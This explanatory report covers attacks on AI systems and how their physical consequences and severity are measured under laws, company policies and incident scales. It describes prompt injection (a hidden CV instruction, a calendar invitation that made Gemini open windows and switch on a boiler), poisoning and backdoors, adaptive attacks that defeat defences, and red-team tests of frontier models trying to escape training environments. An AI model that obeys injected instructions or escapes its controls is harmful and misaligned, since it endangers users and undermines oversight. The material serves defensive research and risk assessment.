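# Catastrophic consequences of attacks on AI systems in homes, cities, infrastructure and defence

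## What is an attack on an AI system, and what stands between it and physical harm?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate act that makes the system give wrong outputs, obey the attacker, leak information or stop working. The target may be a program that labels camera images, one that forecasts electricity demand, or a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, which reads and writes text and can now operate other programs. Households, transport companies, utilities, hospitals, intelligence agencies and armed forces use such systems. How much harm an attack does depends heavily on what the system controls. For example, a trick that makes a program mislabel a photograph could do much more harm if the program also opens valves.

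The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) distinguishes three kinds of event that public discussion tends to confuse. SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* lists them as attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The (DHS) guidelines are for owners and operators of critical infrastructure: power, water, transport, health care and other services whose loss would endanger the public. Suppose a waterworks uses a predictive model to dose chlorine. A criminal who gets a chatbot to write malware that shuts the works down has carried out an attack using AI. Corrupting the model so that it doses wrongly would be an attack on the AI system. If the model doses wrongly because engineers trained it on readings from a broken sensor, the event is a failure in design or implementation, which DHS, as quoted by ClearanceJobs,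 calls deficiencies in planning, structure, implementation or execution. DHS used the same three categories again in a separate, voluntary framework, summarised by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

This distinction matters when estimating the total danger. If hackers cause a blackout with AI-written malware, that is not evidence about the safety of the utility's own AI, though it may show how much a blackout costs. During an incident, operators may not know which kind of event they face, because a model under attack can look the same from outside as one that is merely performing badly.

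### The kinds of attack

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, sorts attacks by where the attacker intervenes. An input attack changes what the AI perceives without changing the AI itself. A poisoning attack corrupts the process that produces the AI, so the finished system is faulty. Comiter wrote mainly about systems that classify things, and his division still works well for cameras and sensors. Language models have since made another kind of attack possible, prompt injection, and any practical list also needs two older methods that require no knowledge of machine learning.

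*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) shows how easy an **input attack** can be. A common image-recognition program identified a photograph of Healy Hall, a turreted building at Georgetown University, as a castle with 85.8% confidence. Lohn then used openly published techniques to make a series of small changes to the image. The picture looked the same to a person, but the program now classified it as a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. Input attacks also work on physical objects. The best-known example is Comiter's stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it.

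Lohn's example of **data poisoning** is an attacker who wants to get malware past an antivirus program that learns from experience. Without breaking into any system, the attacker first distributes a harmless program that resembles the malware. The antivirus program learns that such code is safe and later lets the malware through.

A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Lohn imagines a manufacturer whose automatic ordering system uses past monthly demand to calculate how many parts to send to each factory. An attacker poisons the records so that, whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan in one month, the system sends half the usual amount of tank oil to Syria in the next. The pattern makes no sense to a person, which helps to hide it, and the system can work normally until somebody ships that many screws.

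In **prompt injection**, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

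In an **ordinary break-in**, an intruder steals an administrator's password, gets into the computer that runs the model, and changes the model's settings or replaces it. In a **denial-of-service** attack, the attacker overloads the system with traffic, or with inputs designed to use a lot of computing power, until it responds too slowly to be useful.

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, identifies eleven attack types that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. It leaves out ordinary break-ins because it assumes general security measures are already in place. That scope is sensible for a technical guide, but an assessment of consequences has to include ordinary break-ins, since an intruder with full control of the machine can do at least as much damage as one who has to trick the model.

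Security specialists divide the damage from an attack into three types. A system loses integrity when it does or reports the wrong thing, confidentiality when it leaks information, and availability when it doesn't work when someone needs it.

| Attack | What it mainly damages | How |
|---|---|---|
| Input attack | Integrity | The AI misreads a scene, a sound or a file |
| Data poisoning | Integrity, sometimes confidentiality | The AI learns a false pattern; some poisoning also makes training data leak |
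| Backdoor | Integrity | The AI works normally until the trigger appears |
| Prompt injection | Integrity and confidentiality | The AI takes actions for the attacker or reveals private data |
| Ordinary break-in | All three | The intruder can alter, copy or switch off the system |
| Denial of service | Availability | The AI slows down or stops |

Physical harm comes mostly from attacks on integrity and availability. Attacks on confidentiality can help an attacker prepare for these. Lohn points out that an attacker who has built a close copy of a model can study it to work out how to defeat the original. The categories also overlap. Comiter describes an attack that makes a video alarm classify every passing stray cat as a threat. The attack first damages integrity, but its aim is to cause so many false alarms that the owner switches the system off, after which a real intruder can walk in.

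### Why the weaknesses persist

Comiter's central claim is that such attacks exploit "inherent limitations in the underlying AI algorithms that currently cannot be fixed". Once somebody finds an ordinary software flaw, a programmer can correct the code, but a trained model has no faulty line to correct. It relies on statistical patterns learned from examples, and those patterns are dependable only for things that resemble the examples. An attacker can vary a road sign or a photograph in endless ways, and no set of examples can cover them all. Engineers also cannot simply look inside a large neural network for weak spots, because nobody fully understands what it has learned. Comiter allowed that researchers might one day find a technical fix for some of these limitations.

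Language models have a different flaw with a similar result. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers fixed that by making the database treat such text strictly as data. A language model can't enforce that separation, because the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV reach it as one stream of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing inside the model marks where instructions end and data begin. Developers can train a model to prioritize its user's instructions, or can mark outside material as untrusted. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever fully fix the flaw.

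Defences that look strong in their inventors' tests often fail when attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its own safety rules. Most of the original tests had found that attacks almost never worked. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence using automated search, reinforcement learning and human volunteers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences tried to keep the model's attention on the trusted request, one by marking text and the other by repeating the request. The adapted attacks got past them more than 95% of the time, compared with as little as 1% for a stock set of attacks. The team notes that variants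 of simple, known attacks have also regularly broken defences for image classifiers. The team knew how each defence worked and had plenty of computing power. Security researchers conventionally assume that attackers have these advantages, and a state could have them, but many criminals could not.

Contests against commercial models give lower figures. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. Contestants attacked AI agents, which are systems that take actions through tools or other software. To score, a contestant usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.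 Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes came at a roughly steady pace throughout, so the contestants were not running out of ideas. Unlike a real attacker, they could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

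Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than a success rate like 0.5% would imply if attempts were independent, because some tasks are much easier to subvert than others. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood everything that contestants tried in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. If attempts were independent, a 0.5% rate would give an attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and 92% in 500. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) measured the effect of repeated attempts directly, using a language model as the attacker. The attacker trained against one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and then tried its methods on the sturdier GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded 2.9% of the time with one attempt and 7.3% with ten, whereas independent attempts would have given about 25% with ten. Practice on the actual target may help more than persistence. Training against Terra raised the attacker's success against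 that model within ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0%, but the researchers lacked the budget to train against Sol.

Other tests from 2026 gave broadly similar results, with large differences between models. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) found that attacks on one agent system fully succeeded in 5.6% of 14,560 runs, and that the system explicitly refused in 68.4%. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that included many smaller and older models, attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average. In the same benchmark, they compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when attack text was present. An attacker who cannot take control of a system may still make it much less useful, which harms people who depend on it.

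Protection outside the model has done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations of defence against an adaptive attacker trying to extract planted secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was a check in ordinary program code, which examined each answer before it reached the user and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can find a known secret in text fairly easily, but deciding whether an order to open a breaker is legitimate would be harder. Still, the result fits Lohn's 2020 advice that robustness would come from the design of the whole system, and David C's more recent advice to limit a model's actions with fixed rules that do not depend on another language model.

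Comiter's claim has held up in its strict form, since none of these tests found a model that a persistent attacker could not get past. But defence is still worthwhile. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest, so the way developers train a model makes a real difference. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the same competition up to August 2026, with scenarios built around irreversible acts such as destroying data or sending money.

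### From a wrong output to physical harm

An attack on an AI system can cause a disaster only if five conditions all hold, so making the model misbehave is not enough. First, the attacker has access to something that the AI reads, learns from or runs on. Second, the attacker can steer the AI's output. Third, the AI has authority over something that matters. Fourth, no person or device stops the resulting action. Fifth, the effect spreads widely or lasts a long time.

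A hypothetical thermostat hijacking illustrates the conditions. A household's AI assistant reads incoming email and controls the heating, and a prankster wants to turn the temperature up to its maximum one evening in May.

The prankster can reach the AI easily, since anyone who knows the address can send an email. Prompt injection and input attacks often require less access than conventional hacking, because the attacker only has to put something where the AI will come across it. An AI that reads only its own sensors inside a locked plant is harder to reach, and an attacker would probably need an insider, a supplier or an ordinary break-in.

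Steering is less certain to work. Going by the contest figures, one email would most likely fail against a well-defended model, and the prankster would also have to guess which devices the assistant controls. The chances would be better against a weaker model or with a few hundred emails.

Authority means what an AI can do without a person's approval, and owners control it more directly than the other conditions. The prank warms the house only if the assistant can set the temperature itself; an assistant that can only suggest a temperature would just show an odd suggestion on a screen. This distinction between AI that acts and AI that advises applies in every larger setting, and it matters most in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps, valves, generators and breakers. Office computers handle information, so someone usually has to decide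 to act on a wrong output before it has a physical effect, whereas in operational technology the output may directly move a valve.

*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reviewed official reports and research on finance, water and energy. It found no explicit example of generative AI (the family that includes language models) in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Older kinds of machine learning had a limited role there, partly because operators feared errors in critical equipment, though the energy sector was already considering real-time control with people supervising. By August 2026, *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, described general-purpose AI as increasingly present in the operational environments of infrastructure. It recommends "bounded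 deployment", in which the operator limits an AI's permissions and connections, requires human approval for some steps and keeps a way to undo what the AI has done.

An attacker can cause unsafe actions even through an AI system that only gives advice. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company that runs a transmission grid uses an AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant cannot control the grid itself. An attacker corrupts one of the documents it uses, and during a stressful shift it recommends an unsafe switching step that looks like normal procedure. The human operator is supposed to check this advice but, short of time and tired of alarms, carries it out.

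In the house in May, many things can stop the action. The thermostat may refuse any setting above a fixed limit, whatever the assistant sends it, or a resident may feel the heat and turn the dial down. Lohn similarly points out that a car that misreads a stop sign may still brake because its radar or laser sensor has detected crossing traffic. These protections work best when they do not depend on the AI that the attacker has fooled. The contest's rule about concealment matters because a user who sees only the assistant's final message may have no reason to check anything. People can feel that a room is too warm, but they might not notice a wrong setting in a chemical process for a while.

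Suppose nobody is at home and the thermostat accepts the setting. The attack has now met four conditions, but the result is a stuffy house and a larger heating bill, because the effect stays in one building and ends when somebody comes back. The attack would be dangerous in other circumstances, for instance if the attacker switched the heating off in a cold January while a frail person who could not reach the dial was inside. It would be a catastrophe only if a single act reached a very large number of homes at once.

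If each condition held one time in ten, given that the earlier ones already did, the whole chain would complete once in 100,000 attempts. This number is only an illustration, and such calculations tend to understate the risk because attackers look for systems where several conditions already hold. One act can also satisfy more than one condition. An attacker who corrupts a supplier's update to many utilities gains access, control over the output and wide reach in a single step. The remaining barriers are the limits on what each AI may do and any person or system that can still intervene.

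## How is the severity of such an attack measured?

An attack that meets all five conditions may leave one house cold for an evening or a whole city cold for days. Legislators, AI companies and emergency planners have each set a severity threshold somewhere between those outcomes, and the thresholds differ widely. A hypothetical event makes them easier to compare.

Suppose an AI system runs a northern city's district heating, in which central plants pipe hot water to 100,000 homes. In January an attacker corrupts an update to the AI system, causing it to shut down the plants and wreck some of the pumps. Engineers take three days to restore the heat. Eighty people die and the damage comes to $600 million.

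### What counts as harm

Nearly everyone who measures severity counts deaths, but the count is often less certain than it looks. Cold kills largely through heart attacks, strokes and chest infections, and some of the victims might have died that month anyway. Statisticians would compare deaths in the city with the number they expect in an ordinary January, so the figure of 80 would have a margin of error. If the range were 45 to 115, nobody could be sure that the event had passed a legal threshold of 50.

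Financial losses are harder to compare because people count different things. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British body that grades cyber events, adds up six kinds of cost, including lost business, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and supply chain losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. That headline refers to a conventional cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025. The attack stopped production for several weeks and hurt more than 5,000 organisations, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). Much of such a loss comes from cars that were never built, so a law that counts only property damage might leave most of it out.

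The number of people affected means little without knowing how long the failure lasted. If a million people lose their heating for 15 minutes, they spend a total of 250,000 person-hours without it. If 1,000 people lose it for 250 hours, or about ten days, the total is the same, but only the longer failure is likely to kill anyone.

Severity also depends on how easily the damage can be reversed. If the attacker had only switched the plants off, engineers could have restarted them within hours, but the broken pumps made the failure last three days. Large pumps and transformers can take months to replace if no spare is available. Some losses cannot be reversed, including deaths and the exposure of secrets to an enemy.

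The loss of a state's ability to govern or defend itself is the hardest harm to quantify. An attack that stopped a country's air-defence software from detecting incoming aircraft or missiles during a crisis might kill nobody and damage nothing that day, yet leave the government unable to resist an invasion or the threat of one. Counting deaths and financial losses would capture almost none of this harm until a war began.

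### A simple estimate

A first estimate of the loss needs only four numbers:

loss = units reached × harm per unit and hour × hours + cascade losses

A cascade is a failure in one system that causes failures in others that depend on it. In the heating attack, assume that each hour without heat costs a home's occupants and the heating company $50 in total, counting hotel bills, missed work and burst pipes. The cost is then 100,000 homes × $50 × 72 hours = $360 million. Adding $240 million for closed shops, flooded offices and overloaded hospitals gives the $600 million above. The same formula can be used for deaths. At one death per 120,000 home-hours, the outage's 7.2 million home-hours would mean 60 deaths. A further 20 people die of carbon monoxide poisoning from stoves and heaters used to keep warm.

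The formula shows which numbers matter most. Doubling the reach or the duration doubles the first part of the loss, so an attack through a shared supplier can be much worse than an equally skilful attack on one house.

However, this formula goes wrong in several ways, one of which is that harm per hour is rarely constant. A well-insulated flat stays tolerable for half a day, so a more realistic version might count no loss for the first 12 hours and $60 an hour after that. Over 72 hours this gives $3,600 per home, the same as the constant rate. But if engineers restored the heat after 24 hours, the loss would be $720 per home, while the constant rate predicts $1,200. Early repair therefore prevents more loss than the simple formula suggests.

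The units also differ, yet a nursing home and an empty holiday flat each count as one connection. An attacker who could choose targets would not pick them at random. Heat returns to different districts at different times, too. A better estimate adds up the harm hour by hour during the recovery, separately for each type of building.

The cascade term is the hardest to estimate because it grows with the other terms, sometimes in jumps. For example, hospitals may absorb 200 extra patients without difficulty but start turning people away at 300. *Systemic Cyber Risk Reduction*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides the national function "supply water" into smaller tasks such as treating contamination, then into the utilities that do them, their reservoirs and finally the internet-connected valves at a reservoir. A flaw in a valve can affect the whole function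 and others that depend on it. Analysts can in principle trace such links, but simply adding 10% or 50% for cascades is a guess.

Finally, the formula gives results in deaths or dollars, and somebody has to decide whether to combine them. If the city valued each life at $10 million, a round figure within the range US agencies use to evaluate safety rules, the deaths would add $800 million and bring the total to $1.4 billion. That is above the billion-dollar threshold in the American state laws described below, but those laws count harm to people and damage to property separately.

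### Thresholds in law and company policy

A severity threshold is the number of deaths or amount of damage above which an event counts as catastrophic. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets it at the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also contains two conditions that matter more for attacks on AI than these numbers do.

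The first is the type of model. SB 53 applies to frontier models, defined as broad, general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Brookings estimates that there are about five to eight such companies. A specialised program that controls heating plants would almost certainly fall outside the law, even if an attack on it killed many people.

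The second condition is that the model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The legislators seem to have been thinking mainly of AI that somebody misuses or that acts on its own. If an attacker hijacked a heating assistant built on a frontier model, lawyers could argue over whether a tricked model had "evaded" its user's control, and whether shutting off the heat would amount to murder or assault, since both crimes usually depend on a state of mind.

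SB 53 deals with tampering more directly in its definition of a "critical safety incident". The term includes unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its output), or changes to or theft of them, if even one person is injured or killed as a result. The developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

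New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same definitions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion and the same three kinds of conduct, but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

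The number 50 has no scientific basis, and both states had earlier considered a higher one. A draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original act set it at over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. The death toll from the heating attack exceeds both current thresholds but would not have met either of the earlier ones.

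The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a person's death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and the AI need not be a frontier model. The heating attack clearly qualifies. If nobody had died and nothing had broken, the answer would depend on whether the disruption was irreversible, and a three-day interruption that ends with the heat back on arguably is not. The threshold is much lower than one for catastrophe because it is meant to trigger reporting and investigation.

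AI companies also set thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The heating attack would have to cost over 300 times as much to reach even $200 billion. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. It also considers whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Few of the other standards here include reversibility.

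For legal purposes, OpenAI also uses a much lower threshold than the severe harm its own safety policy was built around. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under this framework, the risks OpenAI must manage include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or loss. The framework states that the two policies may define catastrophe differently.

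In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the policy's critical level for cyber capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at that level and still linked to the framework's 2025 update. The cyber category covers what attackers could do with the model as a tool, but does not measure what would happen to a hospital or a city if somebody attacked an AI it depended on.

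### Graded scales

Emergency officials have to decide which incident to deal with first, so they need finer distinctions than catastrophic or not. In the United States, CISA uses the National Cyber Incident Scoring System, in which staff answer questions in eight categories, such as the effect on services and how hard recovery will be. According to Cyber Policy Portal, staff multiply each answer's score by its category's weight and add up the results to get a number from zero to 100, which determines a colour-coded priority level.

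In a simplified version with three categories weighted 50%, 30% and 20%, an incident that scores 100, 60 and 20 gets 50 + 18 + 4 = 72. An incident that scores 100 for its effect on services, the category weighted 50%, and 0 in the other two gets only 50, however many people depend on those services. With any average, mild results in some categories can offset a terrible result in another. Anyone can try the arithmetic in US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, but it uses notional values that differ from the government's, so outsiders can't work out the official score for the heating attack.

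CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* describe the levels in words. The highest, Emergency (black), means an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or the lives of people in the US. The next, Severe (red), means that a significant impact on public health, national security or other national interests is likely. While the heat is off and residents are in danger, the attack fits the description of an emergency. A week later, the death toll is higher but the threat is no longer imminent. The scale ranks incidents by how urgently they need a response, not by their total losses.

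The severity tests in the state laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act are based on a single incident, whereas the American schema also includes whether several incidents belong to one campaign. This difference matters because an attacker who shut down a different town's heating every week might never kill 50 people at once.

Britain uses several severity scales for different purposes. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts an attack in its top category, a national cyber emergency, if it either causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, and also leads to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. If the heating attack happened in a British city, three days without heat and 80 deaths would very likely put it in this category, and ministers would take charge of the response.

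The CMC, by contrast, does not count deaths. It was set up outside government, partly so that insurers could agree on what counts as a systemic event, one that hits many organisations together. Its ratings start at losses of £100 million for category 1 and rise to more than £5 billion for category 5, according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*. A committee of experts aims to place each event on a grid within 30 days. One axis is the cost to the British economy. Sources differ on the other. WiredGov's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* gives it as the number of UK organisations affected, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* gives it as the number of citizens. The difference would matter here, because the attack hits 100,000 homes but perhaps only a few hundred firms.

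Computer Weekly reports that an event costing between £100 million and £1 billion, and affecting less than 0.1% of the population, was rated category 2. The faulty CrowdStrike security update that accidentally disrupted Windows computers worldwide in July 2024 was rated category 3, as was the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. The heating attack's $600 million cost is below £1 billion at any recent exchange rate, so it would probably be rated category 2, with or without the deaths.

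For the UK's National Risk Register, officials write a plausible bad scenario, such as a cyberattack on the transport sector, and judge how much harm it would do and how likely it is. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber* page of the register shows five levels of impact (minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic) and five bands of likelihood, from under 0.2% to over 25%. The page gives no figures for deaths or costs in pounds at each impact level, so a reader cannot grade the heating attack from the chart alone. Keeping likelihood on a separate axis is still sensible, because it distinguishes a frightening but unlikely scenario from a probable one.

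The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that first classifies AI events by whether they caused harm. An event is an incident if an AI system's use or malfunction led to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly have done so but did not. One entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, labels attacks on industrial controllers an incident because disruption was already under way. In that case AI was the attackers' tool, not their target, and an AI wrote the label, which does not represent the OECD's official view. By the same reasoning, the heating attack is an incident. It would have been a hazard if an engineer had noticed the corrupted update before anyone installed it, even with the same attacker, skill and intended death toll.

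| Standard | What decides the result | The heating attack: 80 deaths, $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property; frontier models and listed conduct only | Large enough, but probably outside the laws because of the type of AI |
| Earlier versions of both | Over 100 people or $1 billion | Too small |
| EU AI Act | Any death, or other serious harm | Serious incident |
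| Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Far too small |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion | Large enough, if an OpenAI model contributed |
| US priority levels | Threat to lives, services or government | Emergency by its description, while the heat is off |
| NCSC categories | Disruption, security, loss of life | Very likely the top category |
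| CMC categories | Cost and number affected | Probably 2 out of 5 |
| National Risk Register | Officials' judgement of a scenario | No grade from the published chart |
| OECD monitor | Whether harm has happened | Incident |

Much of the disagreement is harmless, because insurers, ministers and regulators have different decisions to make. It becomes a problem when somebody quotes a grade without naming the scale. A newspaper could truthfully call the heating attack either a national emergency or a category 2 event, and readers would form opposite impressions of how serious it was.

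### Why a vulnerability score does not measure harm to society

The severity score that most security staff see every day comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw (for example, whether the attack works over the internet and whether it requires a password) and how badly exploiting it would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected systems.

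The same camera software might monitor a bird feeder in one place and a railway crossing in another. A flaw in it would have the same CVSS base score in both places, say 9.8, because the score doesn't account for how people use the product. The score also leaves out how many cameras a single attack could reach, how long repairs would take and whether a guard at the crossing could step in. Users can adjust CVSS scores for their own circumstances, which vendors can't know when they publish the base score. The newest version also lets users record a danger to human safety.

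The American government uses more than the base score even to rank its own repairs. AWARE, an agency scoring method described in a CISA fact sheet (2023), multiplies a scaled CVSS score by the age of the flaw, a weight for threat and impact, and a factor that allows a grace period. Departments can use the result to decide what to fix first, but it does not count deaths or homes without heat.

CVSS fits attacks on AI especially badly because the harm from a prompt injection depends heavily on the authority the owner has given the model. Some researchers have built separate risk scores for attacks on home assistants, partly to account for the physical effects.

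### Estimating events that have never happened

No attack on an AI system has yet killed 80 people, so there are no records for calculating how often such attacks might happen or how severe they would be. Planners still want estimates, sometimes for systems that are not yet finished. In *Cyber100 Compass*, a report from an American national laboratory, Martin, Neely and colleagues (2024) set out to quantify cyber risks for power systems moving to high levels of renewable energy. Four methods are common for such problems, and each can fail in a different way.

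In **scenario modelling**, analysts write out a chain of events and estimate the loss at each step, as Lloyd's and the research group GovAI have done for blackouts. *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Prioritization* (Jablanski, 2023) offers a method for choosing which chains to study. The owner of a plant traces each possible attack from a failure of the controls to its effects on the surrounding area, ranks the attacks, and bases a practice exercise on the worst. According to the Atlantic Council, which published the paper, the method also gives each site a standard priority score, so that officials can compare a waterworks in one county with a power station in another.

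A model's weakness is its inputs. Duration is one of the most important, but Jablanski notes that data on the average time to recover from cyber incidents does not exist at scale. If the heating engineers needed ten days instead of three, the first part of the estimate would rise from $360 million to $1.2 billion, so whether the event passes the billion-dollar mark would depend on a guessed repair time. A detailed scenario can also seem more probable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely.

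**Expert elicitation** replaces missing data with structured guesses. Researchers ask specialists for a range or a probability, often after testing them on questions with known answers, and combine the replies. The result can depend on how they are combined. If five experts put the yearly chance of an attack like the one on the heating system at 0.1% and a sixth puts it at 5%, the median is 0.1% but the average is about 0.9%. Neither figure is obviously right, because the sixth expert may know something the others don't or may be an alarmist. Experts on unprecedented attacks can't learn from their mistakes the way weather forecasters do, by finding out the next day whether it rained. If the experts have all read the same reports, their agreement is also weak evidence.

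In a **red-team exercise**, people authorized by the owner try to break into the system. AI models can now do this too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to escape from the closed environments in which it trains them. These exercises test whether an attacker can get in and steer the output. A successful one proves that the attack is possible, which a risk model or a panel of experts could not do. An unsuccessful one proves much less, because the next attacker may have more time or a better idea. OpenAI's governance framework similarly treats a one-time test of what a model can do as a lower bound. Red teams also stop before they hurt anyone, so they learn little about the size of the loss. For example, the prompt-injection contest described earlier counted how often contestants hijacked an agent, and its results cannot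 be converted into deaths or dollars.

A **stress test** assumes that the attack has succeeded. The operator removes the AI, or feeds it wrong readings in a simulator, and measures how long the service lasts. The heating company, for example, would switch off the AI and run its plants by hand. Being able to do this is called manual fallback, and it shortens outages more than almost anything else.

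But operators cannot safely run this test under the conditions they most need to know about. A responsible company would test one plant on a mild day in May, after warning the staff, while the others kept running. In the attack, all the plants fail together in January, when some pumps are broken and half of the people who remember the manual controls are asleep or retired.

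## What could an attacker do through the AI in people's homes?

The thermostat hijacking described earlier was hypothetical, but the kind of assistant it would require already exists. Older home assistants matched each spoken or typed request to a fixed list of commands. Newer ones run on a language model that can also read the owner's email and calendar and choose which device to operate.

### The calendar invitation that opened a window

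In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in a home. They put instructions for the model in the invitation's title, which Gemini read when the calendar's owner asked about upcoming events. In separate experiments, Gemini then opened internet-connected windows, switched on a boiler and turned on the lights. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and homes.

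Google had tried to stop one part of Gemini from triggering another. A central model plans the work and gives each task to a specialised agent, such as one for the calendar or one for home devices. Only the central model can start an agent, so the calendar agent could not operate the boiler. But the central model has to read the calendar agent's answer, which included the event title containing the attacker's instructions. Those instructions stayed in the conversation, and when the owner made an ordinary reply, the central model started the home agent.

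The attacker needed a laptop, some computing skill and the victim's email address. Calendar settings determine whether an invitation appears automatically, and they can exclude unknown senders. Nassi and colleagues assumed that most people keep the default. A stricter setting might not stop a coworker or former partner, who may already count as a known sender.

The paper covers 14 attack scenarios. Besides controlling devices in the house, the researchers made Gemini delete appointments, reveal a phone's location, send the titles of meetings to an outside website and start a video call that showed the user. The attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android phones. The paper explains how an attacker could build on the team's attacks to phish users or spread a worm by email. Its scenario for planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory relies on another researcher's earlier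 demonstration. The team filmed its attacks but reported no success rates, so it isn't clear how many invitations an attacker would have to send.

### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a standard for car cybersecurity to score each attack's impact and likelihood. The impact score is the worst of the attack's financial, operational, safety and privacy ratings. For example, a financial loss above $10,000 is rated critical, and so is a physical effect that could kill the user. The likelihood score is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3, which cover the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs, how often an opportunity arises, and how much the victim has to do.

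The window attack is rated 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 2 for knowledge, 3 for preparation time, 3 for opportunity and 2 for the victim's part. These ratings average 2.5, and an average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The researchers rated the safety impact of an open window as severe, because a burglar could climb in, and its privacy impact as critical, because somebody could photograph the resident. In their risk table, a critical impact and a very likely attack give a critical risk.

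The paper rates four of the 14 scenarios as critical, two as very high and four as high. It gives the share of threats rated high or worse as 73%, although ten out of 14 is 71%.

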